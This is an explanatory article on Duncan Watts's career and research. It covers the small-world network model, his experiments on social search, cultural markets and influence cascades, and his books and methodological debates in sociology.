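# Duncan Watts: career and work, from small-world networks to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab

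## How did a navy officer trained in physics come to write the small-world paper?

Duncan Watts (born 1971) is a social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He helped to found network science, the study across disciplines of how the pattern of links in a system affects its behaviour, and computational social science, which is social research that uses large digital datasets, online experiments and computer models. He started out in physics and made his name with a three-page paper in *Nature* in 1998, "Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks", written with his doctoral adviser, the mathematician Steven Strogatz. A network is a set of things (nodes) and the links (edges) between them, such as people and their friendships. The paper explained how people can live in tight local circles and still be only a short chain of acquaintances away from almost anyone else.

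The dates of his posts below come from Watts's *Curriculum Vitae*.

- 1988–1993: Royal Australian Navy, as a midshipman until 1991 and then a sub-lieutenant
- 1993–1997: teaching and research assistant, Cornell University, while working on his PhD
- 1997–1998: postdoctoral fellow, Lazarsfeld Center for the Social Sciences, Columbia University
- 1998–1999: postdoctoral fellow, Santa Fe Institute
- 1999–2000: postdoctoral fellow, Sloan School of Management, MIT
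- 2000–2009: sociology department, Columbia University (tenure in 2003, full professor from 2006)
- 2007–2012: principal research scientist, Yahoo! Research
- 2012–2019: principal researcher and partner, Microsoft
- 2019 onwards: Stevens University Professor, University of Pennsylvania

The Columbia and Yahoo entries overlap by two years. In its biography of Watts, the National Academy of Sciences ends the Columbia period in 2007, when he started at Yahoo.

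### From the navy to Cornell

Watts grew up in Toowoomba, Queensland. He earned his physics degree from the University of New South Wales in 1991 through the Australian Defence Force Academy, which also gave him his officer's commission, according to *Duncan J. Watts, Ph.D*, his staff page at Penn's Annenberg School. In his final year he came across chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction fails, and wrote his honours thesis on it.

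The navy had no use for chaos theory, and Watts recalls in *Should You Go To Grad School?* that his bad eyesight kept him from going to sea, so he did mostly administrative jobs and looked for a way out. He applied for a Rhodes scholarship to Oxford two years in a row and reached the final round both times, but didn't win. In the second year he also applied to some American universities, which he chose by looking up the addresses of authors he had read for his thesis. Cornell's Department of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics accepted him. The commodore in charge of navy personnel wondered why anyone who already had the best job in the world would want a PhD, but the navy let Watts go.

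Watts arrived at Cornell in 1993, aged 22, knowing nobody in the country. The chaos theorists he had hoped to study with had all left the department, and he had to teach introductory mechanics, a course he had never taken. He was thinking of moving to MIT when Strogatz, a young professor there, came to Cornell to give a seminar. Watts didn't know that the seminar was a job interview. When he later phoned to ask whether Strogatz would supervise him at MIT, Strogatz said he was coming to Cornell in a couple of months, so Watts stayed.

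Strogatz worked on coupled oscillators, things such as crickets that each keep their own rhythm and can synchronize by responding to one another.

### Crickets and handshakes

In the summer of 1995 Watts was trying to find out how snowy tree crickets chirp in unison. He describes the work in *Six Degrees*, an episode of the science podcast Undiscovered. He caught the crickets in the Cornell orchard, gave them names like Hercules and Odysseus, put them in a soundproof chamber at night and measured the timing of their chirps. Some nights the cricket he was testing stayed silent, and he sat in the dark for hours.

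The harder problem was theoretical, because anyone who wants to predict whether oscillators will synchronize has to specify which ones respond to which. The models Watts knew all made a "mean-field" assumption, under which every oscillator responds to the average of all the others. In Lerner's *It's a Small World* (2019), a conversation with the Penn network scientist Danielle Bassett, Watts recalls thinking that this was completely false for crickets sitting in trees. But as Severeid and Humphries explain in *Friends, Brains and Crickets* (2021), if crickets listened only to their nearest neighbours, a group on one side of a field could settle into its own rhythm and never line up with the group on the other side.

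A phone call home gave him a third option. His father asked whether he had heard that everyone is only six handshakes away from the president of the United States. He hadn't, and he thought it sounded like a math problem.

Sociologists already called it the small-world problem, and the public knew it as "six degrees of separation", the claim that a chain of about six acquaintances links any two people. The number goes back to the social psychologist Stanley Milgram. *Small-World Networks Can Provide a New Tool to Study Diverse Systems*, a 1998 report in the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today*, describes his 1960s experiment. Milgram sent folders to people in Kansas and Nebraska and named a target person in the Boston area. Anyone who didn't know the target was to pass the folder to a friend they knew by first name who seemed more likely to know the target. The median completed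 chain had six links. This is weaker evidence than the slogan suggests because, as Undiscovered points out, most of the folders never arrived, so the number of links those chains would have needed is unknown.

Watts wondered whether the crickets had something similar. If the number of oscillators and the number of links between them were fixed, would it matter how the links were arranged? Would the whole tree synchronize more easily if every cricket were only a few links from every other?

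Strogatz liked the idea but warned Watts that it would never get him an academic job, because academia is organized by discipline and the project fell between disciplines. Watts replied that he didn't want an academic job, so they went ahead. They told nobody, since Strogatz suspected the project bordered on crackpot science.

The warning was reasonable, but it proved wrong almost immediately. In Watts and Brandt's *Craft, Curiosity, and Knowledge* (2026), an interview by the sociologist Philipp Brandt, Watts says that the Columbia sociologist Harrison White visited Cornell at the start of 1997, pointed him to a whiteboard and asked to hear about his dissertation. White offered him a postdoctoral fellowship. So when the small-world paper came out, Watts, its first author, was working in a centre for the social sciences, though he had never taken a course in sociology.

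### How the model works

In 1996 nobody had a map of who knows whom. Watts and Strogatz got around this by building a family of artificial networks, ranging from completely ordered to completely random, and tracking two quantities across that range.

The characteristic path length, L, measures how far apart people typically are. It is the number of links in the shortest chain between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient, C, measures how cliquish their circles are. It is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist, averaged over all nodes. For example, someone with 10 friends has 45 pairs of friends, and if 30 of those pairs know each other, that person's share is 30/45, or about 0.67.

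The construction goes like this:

1. Put n nodes in a ring and link each one to its k nearest neighbours, half of them on either side.
2. Pick a node and take its link to the next node clockwise. With probability p, detach the far end and reattach it to a random node anywhere on the ring, without duplicating an existing link. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Do the same for every node in turn. Then go round again for the links to second-nearest neighbours, and so on, until every original link has had one chance to move.

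The numbers of nodes and links never change. At p = 0 the ring is intact, and at p = 1 every link has moved and the network is random.

The paper's main example has n = 1,000 nodes with k = 10 links each, or 5,000 links in total. On the intact ring, a message can jump at most five places per step, so it takes 100 steps to reach the farthest node, 500 places away. The average distance is about n/2k = 50 steps. Clustering is high, about 0.67, because nodes close together on the ring share most of their neighbours. In the fully random network, distances are much shorter. A node's 10 neighbours lead to about 100 nodes at two steps and about 1,000 at three, which is the whole network. The general estimate of the average distance is ln n/ln k, here 6.9/2.3 = 3. But clustering also falls, to roughly k/n = 0.01, because two of a node's neighbours are no more likely to be linked than any other two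 nodes.

A network can be cliquish and still have short distances between its nodes, although these two extremes might suggest otherwise. At a small value of p, say 0.01, about 50 of the 5,000 links move. Suppose one of them now joins two nodes that used to be 100 steps apart. Their neighbours are then at most three steps apart, the neighbours of their neighbours at most five, and so on, so this one link shortens the route between thousands of pairs. Clustering changes very little by comparison. A triangle of mutual friends breaks only if one of its three links moves, so at p = 0.01 about 97 per cent of triangles (0.99 cubed) stay intact.

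Watts and Strogatz saw this in their simulations. As p rose from zero, L dropped steeply while C hardly changed. Over a wide range of p, the network had paths nearly as short as a random network's and nearly as much clustering as the ring. They called any network in that range a small-world network.

Strogatz does the same calculation for the whole planet on Undiscovered. If six billion people are arranged in a ring and each has 100 acquaintances, the person on the far side is sixty million steps away. If the acquaintances are chosen at random instead, five steps are enough, since 100 to the fifth power is ten billion. He says that only a sprinkling of random links is needed to make the ring a small world. That sprinkling is small only as a proportion, since rewiring one link in a thousand would create 300 million shortcuts.

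### From the ring to real networks

Watts and Strogatz still had to check whether such networks exist. They needed systems whose every connection was on record, and in the mid-1990s there weren't many. They found three: film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together; the high-voltage grid of the western United States; and the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, whose wiring diagram was on a floppy disk in the Cornell library. They compared each one with a random network that had the same number of nodes and the same average number of links per node.

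| Network | Nodes | Links per node | L, actual | L, random | C, actual | C, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 225,226 | 61 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Western US power grid | 4,941 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| *C. elegans* | 282 | 14 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

All three networks fit the small-world pattern, but not equally well. The actor network looks strongest, with clustering almost 3,000 times the random level, partly because Watts and Strogatz linked everyone in a cast to everyone else in it, so each film adds a clique. The power grid is the weakest case. Its paths are about 50% longer than the random ones, and its clustering coefficient of 0.08 is high only compared with the random value of 0.005. The worm's network has fewer than 300 nodes, and its clustering is between five and six times the random value.

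From three examples, they concluded that the small-world property was probably generic for many large, sparse networks in nature. That was a big claim to make from so little evidence, but it has held up. Severeid and Humphries mention small-world networks found later among dolphins in a New Zealand sound, Indian railways, yeast proteins and *Roget's Thesaurus*. Facebook's data scientists eventually calculated that Facebook users were an average of about five steps apart. But if nearly every network is a small world, learning that a particular network is one doesn't tell you much about it.

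### What the shortcuts do

Watts had started with a question about behaviour, and the last part of the paper returns to it. The main test was a deliberately simple model of an epidemic, in which one infected individual enters a healthy population. Each infected individual stays sick for one unit of time, infects each healthy neighbour with probability r during that time, and then dies or becomes immune. Watts and Strogatz ran the model on their whole family of networks, from ring to random.

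Watts and Strogatz found that the infectiousness r needed for a disease to reach half the population falls quickly as the first few shortcuts appear. A disease too weak to get far on the ring can therefore spread widely in a small world. When a disease is infectious enough to reach everybody regardless, the time it takes drops steeply at small p and changes little after that, much like the path length L.

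Watts and Strogatz were alarmed by how few shortcuts it takes to make a large network small, and that nobody inside the network would notice. Other researchers had already shown that a sexually transmitted disease spreads faster when people have more partners at the same time, but people can notice that risk because they know how many partners they have. A few long-range links elsewhere in the network leave almost everyone's own circle unchanged. Watts told AIP that the danger can seem remote to an individual when it is quite close.

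Shorter experiments on other systems gave mixed results. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, became less likely to end up cooperating as the number of shortcuts grew. Oscillators on a small-world network synchronized almost as readily as in the mean-field model, with a tiny fraction of the links. Watts had hoped for this result in the orchard, though it shows only that crickets could synchronize this way. He never mapped which real crickets listen to which, and when asked on Undiscovered whether he ever worked out what the insects were doing, he said not really.

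### What was new, and what was missing

Watts writes that *Nature* very nearly rejected the paper, and that most of his later career would not have happened if it hadn't been published there. The press received it well. The New York Times article *Mathematicians Prove That It's a Small World* called it the first mathematical explanation of the small-world phenomenon in dynamical systems. "Prove" is too strong, because Watts and Strogatz had formulas only for the two ends of the range and used computer simulation for the middle, where the small worlds are. In 2000, Watts published an approximate solution of the model with the physicists Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore.

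Many of the ideas behind the paper were already familiar. Graph theorists, who study networks in the abstract, had worked out how many links a random network needs before it becomes connected. Sociologists had Milgram's experiment and a long tradition of charting social ties. Mathematicians had for years counted, for fun, the co-authorship steps between themselves and the prolific Paul Erdős. But these groups had little reason to read one another's work. Michelle Girvan of the University of Maryland says in *How the Small-World Model Transformed How We Think about Connectivity* that earlier researchers studied networks within their own fields, while network science looks for common causes of complexity across many applications. The 1998 paper compared networks from an actor database, a power grid and a worm in one table, using the same two measures. That table may have done as much as the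 model to persuade people in other fields that they had a subject in common.

However, the model left out hubs, the nodes with hundreds of links that real networks often have. The Watts–Strogatz procedure moves only one end of a link, so in the main example every node keeps at least five of its ten links. The moved ends land at random around the whole ring, too thinly spread for any node to collect hundreds of them. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a model that produced hubs.

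Northeastern Global News' *Networks are everywhere. These experts helped make them a science* (2026) describes how Barabási and a colleague, Hawoong Jeong, wrote a program that followed hyperlinks from page to page across the World Wide Web. Barabási expected to find a random network. In the 1999 model, a network grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Nodes that gain an early lead therefore extend it, and a few end up enormously connected, as Google and Wikipedia are today. The 1998 ring, by contrast, never grows, and all its nodes start with the same number of links.

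Speaking to AIP in 1998, Watts guessed that any web page might be reachable from any other in about 10 links, and said that very few pages would have more than 100 links. The crawl put the average distance at 19, so his guess was the right order of magnitude. He and Strogatz had explained how cliques and short paths can coexist, but their model could not produce the few heavily linked pages he mentioned. Barabási and Albert addressed a different question, why some nodes have so many more links than others.

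### Should short chains change how people think?

Almost twenty years after the paper, the producers of Undiscovered asked both men what people should do with the knowledge that the world is small. Watts had expected it to change people's outlook and was disappointed that it hadn't. If an epidemic is only ever a few steps away, he said, people ought to care about Ebola in West Africa, unrest in the Middle East and financial contagion in Southeast Asia, because such problems tend to reach them too.

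Strogatz was surprised to hear it. He said the result had hardly changed his own thinking because being linked to someone through a short chain is different from being able to influence them through it. You know the chain exists but have no way of finding it. He also doubted that anyone could bear to feel truly connected to six billion people.

Much depends on what is being passed along. A virus can spread down every link open to it, so nobody has to find the route. In that case the epidemic model supports Watts, because a handful of long-range ties brings a distant outbreak close. A letter or a request for help goes down one link at a time, and at each step somebody has to guess who might be nearer the target and then bother to send it on. Most of Milgram's letters got lost that way, which is Strogatz's point. The 1998 paper can't settle the disagreement, since L counts the links in the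 shortest chain, whether or not anyone along it could find it. Watts and his colleagues later tested whether people can find short chains, using an email version of Milgram's experiment, and published the results in 2003.

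## What did Watts learn about influence and success at Columbia, Yahoo and Microsoft?

Watts joined Columbia's sociology department as an assistant professor in 2000, when his postdoctoral years ended. The year before, the *American Journal of Sociology* had published his article explaining the small-world problem to sociologists. From 2002 to 2007, he also directed the Collective Dynamics Group, a research team.

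The sociologist Linton Freeman, who wrote a history of social network analysis, complained that the newcomers from physics were reinventing tools and rediscovering results that sociologists already had. Watts himself put "new" in quotation marks in the title of his 2004 review of the field for sociologists, "The 'new' science of networks".

The 1998 paper relied on simulated networks and on data others had collected for other purposes. At Columbia, Watts began running experiments on thousands of people over the internet.

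### Can people find the short chains?

Strogatz's objection, that a short chain is little use to someone who can't find it, was already a research problem by 2000. According to the Living Library, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, worked on it soon after the small-world paper. He showed that people who know only their own acquaintances can find short routes only if the chance of knowing someone falls with distance at one specific rate. On the 1998 ring, shortcuts are equally likely to lead anywhere. A letter can get near its target, but then hardly anyone nearby has a shortcut of the right length, so it has to move slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

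Real friendships are unlikely to follow one exact rate. In *Identity and search in social networks*, Watts, Dodds and Newman (2002) offered an explanation that allows more variation. In their model, people sort the world into groups within groups in more than one way at once, such as by place and by occupation. Two people count as close if they are close in any one of these ways. Most friendships form between people who are close, and each person passes a message to the friend who seems closest to the target.

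A message in the model had a 25% chance of being lost at each step, as in Milgram's experiment. The three researchers called a network searchable if at least 5% of messages arrived, which requires chains of about ten steps or fewer. In one test, 102,400 simulated people strongly preferred friends like themselves. When they could judge closeness in only one way, 0.4% of messages arrived, compared with 14.4% when they could judge it in two, because a friend who lives across the country may have a job similar to yours. With more than two or three ways of judging closeness, search gradually got worse, since each person's friends were spread so thinly that the network became nearly random.

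Dodds, Muhamad and Watts then tried it on real people by email in *An experimental study of search in global social networks* (2003). They first wrote to a purchased list of addresses, and fewer than 0.5% replied, but the attempt attracted news coverage that brought in volunteers. More than 60,000 people took part, trying to reach 18 targets in 13 countries, including an archival inspector in Estonia and an army vet in Norway. Senders knew the target's name, location, occupation and education, and could write only to someone they knew. Recipients had to confirm the relationship, so a stranger couldn't finish a chain by looking up the target's address.

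Three-quarters of the sign-ups never led to a first message. Of the 24,163 chains that did start, 384 (1.6%) reached their targets. After the first step, about 37% of recipients passed the message on. At that rate, about one chain in 400 would survive six steps, compared with nearly one in five at the 75% rate in Milgram's experiment.

Dodds's lecture slides *Small-world networks* (2024) reproduce the team's evidence that the other chains ended because people didn't bother to continue them. The dropout rate stayed almost constant from step to step, although it should have risen in longer chains if people were running out of ideas. The team also asked people who hadn't forwarded the message after a week why not, and fewer than 0.3% said they couldn't think of anyone to send it to.

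The completed chains averaged about four steps, but this underestimates the typical length because short chains are more likely to finish. To correct for this, the team divided the number of completed chains of each length by the probability that a chain of that length survives. At a 37% pass-on rate, a seven-step chain is about 20 times less likely to finish than a four-step one, so each completed seven-step chain counts about 20 times as much. The corrected median was five steps within a country and seven between countries.

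Senders' reasons for choosing a recipient fit the 2002 model. At the first step, 33% chose someone who lived closer to the target and 16% chose someone in a similar occupation. By the seventh step, 16% chose by location and 46% by occupation. Well-connected people mattered surprisingly little. Senders in completed chains chose someone for having many friends only 1.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% in failed chains. They also relied more on weak ties, choosing people they knew casually or not well 47% of the time, compared with 25% in failed chains.

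A professor in Ithaca received 168 of the 384 completed chains, while a student in Croatia and an unemployed man in Indonesia received none. Most senders had been to college and more than half were American, so they may have expected the professor to be easy to reach and made the effort. Dodds and colleagues didn't think he was that much closer to everyone, and they concluded that success depends heavily on individual incentives.

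The psychologist Judith Kleinfeld argued instead that completion rates might be low because many people really are cut off from one another, and she compared the social world to lumpy oatmeal. Watts told Columbia Magazine, in *It's a Small World After E-mail*, that his team wanted to know what people were thinking when they made their choices. A second round of the experiment ran until 2007.

In *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments* (2009), Goel, Muhamad and Watts combined both rounds, 162,328 chains in all, and no longer assumed that everyone was equally likely to drop out. Messages went further when the sender had a graduate degree or a high income, as Kleinfeld would expect, and estimated dropout rates ranged from 60% to 80%. The estimated median chain length was still six or seven, but the mean was between 22 and 49, depending on the assumptions, because the few long chains that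 finished were weighted heavily to account for the many that didn't. So about half of all searches could succeed in six or seven steps, while some people would have almost no chance of finding each other.

Maps of whole networks show no such gap. Goel and colleagues cite a study of 180 million instant-messenger users in which the mean distance between users was 6.6 steps and the median was 7. The Facebook average of about five steps comes from a 2011 study of 721 million users. Both studies used data on the entire network, which nobody forwarding a message can see.

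### Eight charts for the same songs

Hit songs sell many times more than the average song, which suggests that they are much better, yet record companies are bad at picking them in advance. One possible explanation is that people copy each other, so a song that gets a few early listeners by luck attracts more. This is hard to test in a real market because nobody can see which songs would have become hits if different ones had found early listeners.

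*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, reported a way round this in 2006. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of bands and songs. Everyone else was randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts.

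In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, the worlds listed them by popularity. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's share differed more from world to world than between random halves of that group. Ranking the songs made success more unequal and harder to predict. In *The New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

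Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. "Quality" here means only what these particular visitors liked when they chose independently. The ranked list also put popular songs where people look first, so some of the extra effect in the second experiment may come from convenience rather than respect for other people's taste.

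Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where companies advertise and people talk to each other. That is plausible, although advertising could make success more predictable if companies spend heavily on the same few songs. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart's ranking so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

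### Who starts a cascade?

If early luck can make a hit, marketers might be able to create that luck by winning over the right people. The idea that a few "influentials" decide what everyone else adopts goes back to Columbia, where the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued in the 1940s and 1950s that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. Watts had held his first postdoc in a centre named after Lazarsfeld.

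In 2002 Watts published a model of cascades, chains of adoptions in which each person's choice prompts others to follow. Watts and Dodds (2007) used it in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* to test the claim about influentials. Each simulated person has a threshold, the fraction of the people they pay attention to who must adopt something before they do. In the main example the average threshold is 18%. At that threshold, one adopter is enough for someone with five contacts, since one in five is 20%, but not for someone with six, since one in six is about 17%.

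Each simulation had 10,000 people and began with a single adopter. When people had very few contacts, too few of them were connected for a cascade to travel far. When they had many, one adopter was too small a fraction of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Large cascades happened only in between, where enough people who would adopt once a single contact had done so were linked to one another. Within this "cascade window", almost anyone could start a large cascade.

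Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the 10% of people who directly influence the most others. When people influenced three others on average, an influential influenced about six but started cascades barely larger than an average person's. In this model, people who influence many others also pay attention to many others, so they are harder to persuade. Most large cascades spread through easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people.

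Real influentials might be far more powerful, so Watts and Dodds also tried networks in which one person influenced 119 others, about 40 times the average. In the sparsest networks where large cascades were possible, influentials started cascades more than ten times as large as average. But cascades in these networks were on average less successful than those ordinary people started in the more equal networks, because easily influenced people had fewer contacts to influence in turn. When the researchers divided the population into close-knit groups, influentials sometimes did worse than average, since they tended to be surrounded by other people who were hard to persuade.

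The researchers had to assume the shape of the network rather than observe real influence because, as Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* explains, it is hard to find out who influences whom. They also left out celebrities and columnists, reasoning that these people influence the public through the media, not in person. They concluded that anyone who claims that influentials matter should specify who influences whom and how.

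### The argument with Malcolm Gladwell

Watts made a bolder argument in public. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, in his bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000), credited a few exceptional people, whom he called connectors, mavens and salesmen, with setting off trends such as the revival of Hush Puppies shoes. Watts told Sanchez, in *Net Savvy*, that this was simply untrue. He argued that you can always find the people a trend started with once it has happened, but if they were special, they should be driving all the other trends too.

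Clive Thompson wrote an article on Watts for the business magazine *Fast Company* in early 2008. In a passage that The Society Pages quotes, he wrote that an average person is just as likely as a well-connected one to start a huge trend. That claim is stronger than Watts and Dodds's own, because influentials in their main model had at least a small advantage.

According to Adweek's *Is the Tipping Point Real?*, Gladwell replied that academic articles can only uncover a small piece of the bigger picture. The marketing writer Seth Godin defended him in Seth's Blog's *The Hyping Point* (2008), writing that people follow those around them and that nobody had claimed a single influential could turn the whole herd. Godin's argument is a reasonable defence of word of mouth, which Watts never disputed, but it doesn't show that the people who start trends are exceptional.

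Some marketing researchers agreed with Watts. Jonah Berger told Nautilus, for its article *What the Tipping Point Missed About the Spread of Ideas*, that no data showed influentials to matter more than a random group of people. By then, though, there was some evidence that they did. Jacob Goldenberg and colleagues reported in 2009 that highly connected members of a Korean social network tended to adopt things earlier than others and affected how fast and how far those things spread. In 2012 Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker published a randomized experiment with a Facebook app. Influential users were hard to influence, as in Watts and Dodds's model, and tended to have influential friends. Watts and Dodds had found that this clustering could weaken influentials, but Aral and Walker thought it might help the app spread, and simulations couldn't settle which was right.

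### Working with company data

Watts moved to Yahoo's New York research lab in 2007, where he led the Human Social Dynamics group. MarketingProfs' *Influencers Shminfluencers* describes him as on sabbatical from Columbia in 2008, which explains why his Columbia and Yahoo dates overlap. At Columbia he had depended on grants, press coverage and a website for teenagers to find subjects. At Yahoo he could work with computer scientists and economists who already had computing power and records of what millions of people did online. Outsiders often can't get such records to check the results.

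Twitter let researchers observe influence outside a simulation, because they could see who followed whom and who posted what. In "Everyone's an influencer" (2011), Eytan Bakshy, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Watts tracked 74 million cascades of links that 1.6 million users started over two months in 2009. The researchers counted it as influence when someone posted a link that an account they followed had already posted. This probably overestimates influence, since two people who read the same newspaper may share the same article independently.

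Most links went no further than the person who first posted them. The largest cascades tended to come from users with many followers whose earlier links had also spread, so some people were, on average, more influential than others. But predictions of which user or link would set off a large cascade were unreliable, and the researchers concluded that marketers should target many people.

They also considered price. If a celebrity gets 100 times as many reposts as an ordinary user but charges 1,000 times as much, a marketer would do better to hire 1,000 ordinary users. Under a wide range of assumptions about costs, people with average or even below-average influence were the best value. The claim that influential people exist but may not be worth what they cost is weaker than the one in the public argument with Gladwell, but better supported.

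In 2012 Watts and several colleagues left Yahoo to found Microsoft Research's New York City lab. There he studied whether something that becomes popular online spreads from person to person, like a disease, or is broadcast by one account with a huge audience. The Twitter study had left this question open.

Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson, Hofman and Watts proposed a measure called structural virality. They drew each cascade as a tree showing who got the item from whom, and took the average number of steps between all pairs of people in it. If one account broadcasts to 100 people, each receiver is one step from the source and two steps from every other receiver, so the average is 1.98. If the same 101 people pass the item along in single file, the average is 34.

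They applied the measure to about a billion links to news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter. Popular items spread in almost every conceivable way, from pure broadcasts to long branching chains. But structural virality was usually low, even for the largest cascades, and the size of a cascade depended mostly on the size of its biggest single broadcast. Much of what people call viral therefore spreads more by broadcast than from person to person. Having a large audience matters a great deal on Twitter, but Watts and Dodds had deliberately left this kind of media influence out of their 2007 work.

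Microsoft's resources also let Watts return to the Music Lab question of how well anyone could predict success with enough information. In a 2016 study of Twitter cascades, he and four colleagues gave their models detailed data on users, content and past performance. The best model explained less than half of the variation in how far links spread.

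## What do his books argue, and how does he want social science to change?

Watts turned his doctoral thesis into *Small Worlds* (1999), a book for readers who could follow the mathematics. He then wrote two books for the general public. *Six Degrees* (2003) explains the science of networks, and *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) is about why people think they understand society better than they do. By 2014 he was telling his fellow sociologists that they made the same mistake, and much of his work since then has been about what to do instead.

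### Six Degrees

Much of *Six Degrees* is a first-hand account of how network science came about, including its false starts. Watts opens with a power failure in August 1996. A line in Oregon sagged into a tree, other lines took on its load and failed in turn, and millions of people across the western United States lost power. Engineers understood the individual lines and generators well, but that wasn't enough to predict how a failure would spread from one to the next. Watts finds the same difficulty in epidemics, computer viruses, financial bubbles and political uprisings.

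He also applies it to organizations. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's supply of one brake valve, and car production soon stopped. More than 200 companies, many of which had never made the part, helped improvise replacements, and Toyota was building cars again within days. Watts argues that engineers at these companies had been solving problems together for years, so they knew whom to ask.

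Barabási had published his own popular book, *Linked*, the year before *Six Degrees*, so general readers had two accounts of the field. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, the sociologist Michael Macy praises Watts's ability to bring technical subjects to life for non-specialists. The range of *Six Degrees* has a drawback, though. Blackouts and uprisings both spread through networks, but a power line fails when it is overloaded, while people decide whether to join an uprising.

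### Everything Is Obvious

Watts begins *Everything Is Obvious* with what common sense does well. People know how to behave at work or on a crowded train without thinking about it, and if they misjudge someone, they usually find out quickly.

People then use the same method where it works badly, guessing what voters or customers will do by imagining being them. Nobody can imagine millions of different people at once, so they picture one typical person and leave out how people influence each other. They also get little feedback on these guesses, because a government that adopts a policy never sees what would have happened without it.

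People rarely notice these failures, because they explain events after learning how they turned out. Watts uses an example from Lazarsfeld to show that a finding can seem obvious whether or not it is true. In 1949, Lazarsfeld listed some findings from a huge study of American soldiers. One was that men from the countryside were in better spirits in the army than men from cities, which seems obvious because country men were used to hard living. Lazarsfeld then revealed that every finding on his list was the reverse of the truth. City men were in better spirits, which seems just as obvious because they were used to crowds and to taking orders.

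Watts makes a similar point about the *Mona Lisa*. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's retelling, the painting was relatively obscure for centuries and became world famous only after a thief took it from the Louvre in the early 1900s. People credit the smile, the background or Leonardo's genius, but the painting had all of these while it was obscure. Watts's own explanation is also weak, because nobody can check whether the painting would have become famous without the theft. Music Lab is better evidence for his view, because the same songs had eight separate chances to become popular.

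His remedy is to rely less on prediction and more on measuring and experimenting. The clothing chain Zara, for example, makes small batches of many designs, sees what sells and makes more of it. Where possible, Watts prefers a controlled experiment. At Yahoo, Randall Lewis and David Reiley studied 1.6 million customers of a retailer and withheld its ads from a random group of them, so they could measure the ads' effect by comparing the groups' spending. This approach works better for a shop that places new orders every week than for a government deciding whether to go to war.

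### Do sociologists rely on common sense too?

In *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014), Watts argued that sociologists depend on common sense more than they realize, though they like to present their discipline as a corrective to it. He thinks many of their theories amount to a folk theory he calls "rationalizable action", which explains what people do by their intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities. Such an explanation makes behaviour understandable, but to be causal it must also be right about what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different.

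Watts gives three reasons why an understandable explanation may not be causal:

- **The frame problem.** Nobody can list in advance every detail that might affect a decision, and people who imagine a situation fill in the details without noticing. In one study, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music, which few people would have thought to include.
- **The indeterminacy problem.** Almost identical crowds can behave in completely different ways. In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which is enough for the second, and soon everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot stops at one person.
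- **The outcome problem.** The importance of an event depends on what happens later. Writing HTML, the language of web pages, became "the invention of the Web" only after other people had built browsers, search engines and online shops.

Watts wants sociologists to run experiments where they can, and elsewhere to test each explanation on cases they didn't use to construct it. Someone who explains revolutions by studying three of them should say what the explanation implies about a fourth, and then check. The fourth revolution can be one that has already happened, and the prediction can be a probability or a general pattern. Watts argues that the small-world model passes this test because it correctly implied that other clustered networks with some random long-range links would have short paths.

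He expected many explanations to weaken under such testing. One study used two datasets, one national and one from Wisconsin, to test whether the people least likely to go to college gain the most from it. The effect was strong for men in the national data and women in Wisconsin, but close to zero for women nationally and men in Wisconsin.

In *Verstehen for Sociology*, Turco and Zuckerman (2017), two sociologists at MIT's business school, defended *verstehen*, Max Weber's term for making sense of what people do through their own reasons. They accepted that an understandable explanation can be wrong, but pointed out that Watts had shown only that empathy isn't enough, not that sociologists would do better without it.

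Their best example is a series of experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as those based on whether people prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky. Yamagishi's team reasoned from the participants' point of view that if everyone knows who is in which group, it is reasonable for people to expect cooperation from their own group and to worry about their reputation in it. The team predicted that the bias would disappear if people knew their own group but their membership wasn't common knowledge, and it did.

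Turco and Zuckerman also criticized Watts's own research. In a small-world network, someone who connects two distant groups may demand something in return for passing information on, a problem that doesn't arise with a virus. People may also need to hear an idea from several contacts before they accept it, and a single shortcut provides only one. Music Lab's visitors were anonymous, so they had no reason to avoid songs that were getting too popular. Songs that took an early lead could therefore keep gaining, unlike real fashions, which fade.

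In his reply, Watts said that he objected to using empathy to judge whether an idea is right. He had never meant to banish empathy, he said, and four extra words in one sentence would have made this clear. In his view, researchers can get their ideas anywhere, including from ethnography, the close observation of people in their own surroundings. He got the idea for the shortcuts in the small-world model by thinking about his own move to Cornell, which had suddenly put his friends in Australia close to his new friends in Ithaca.

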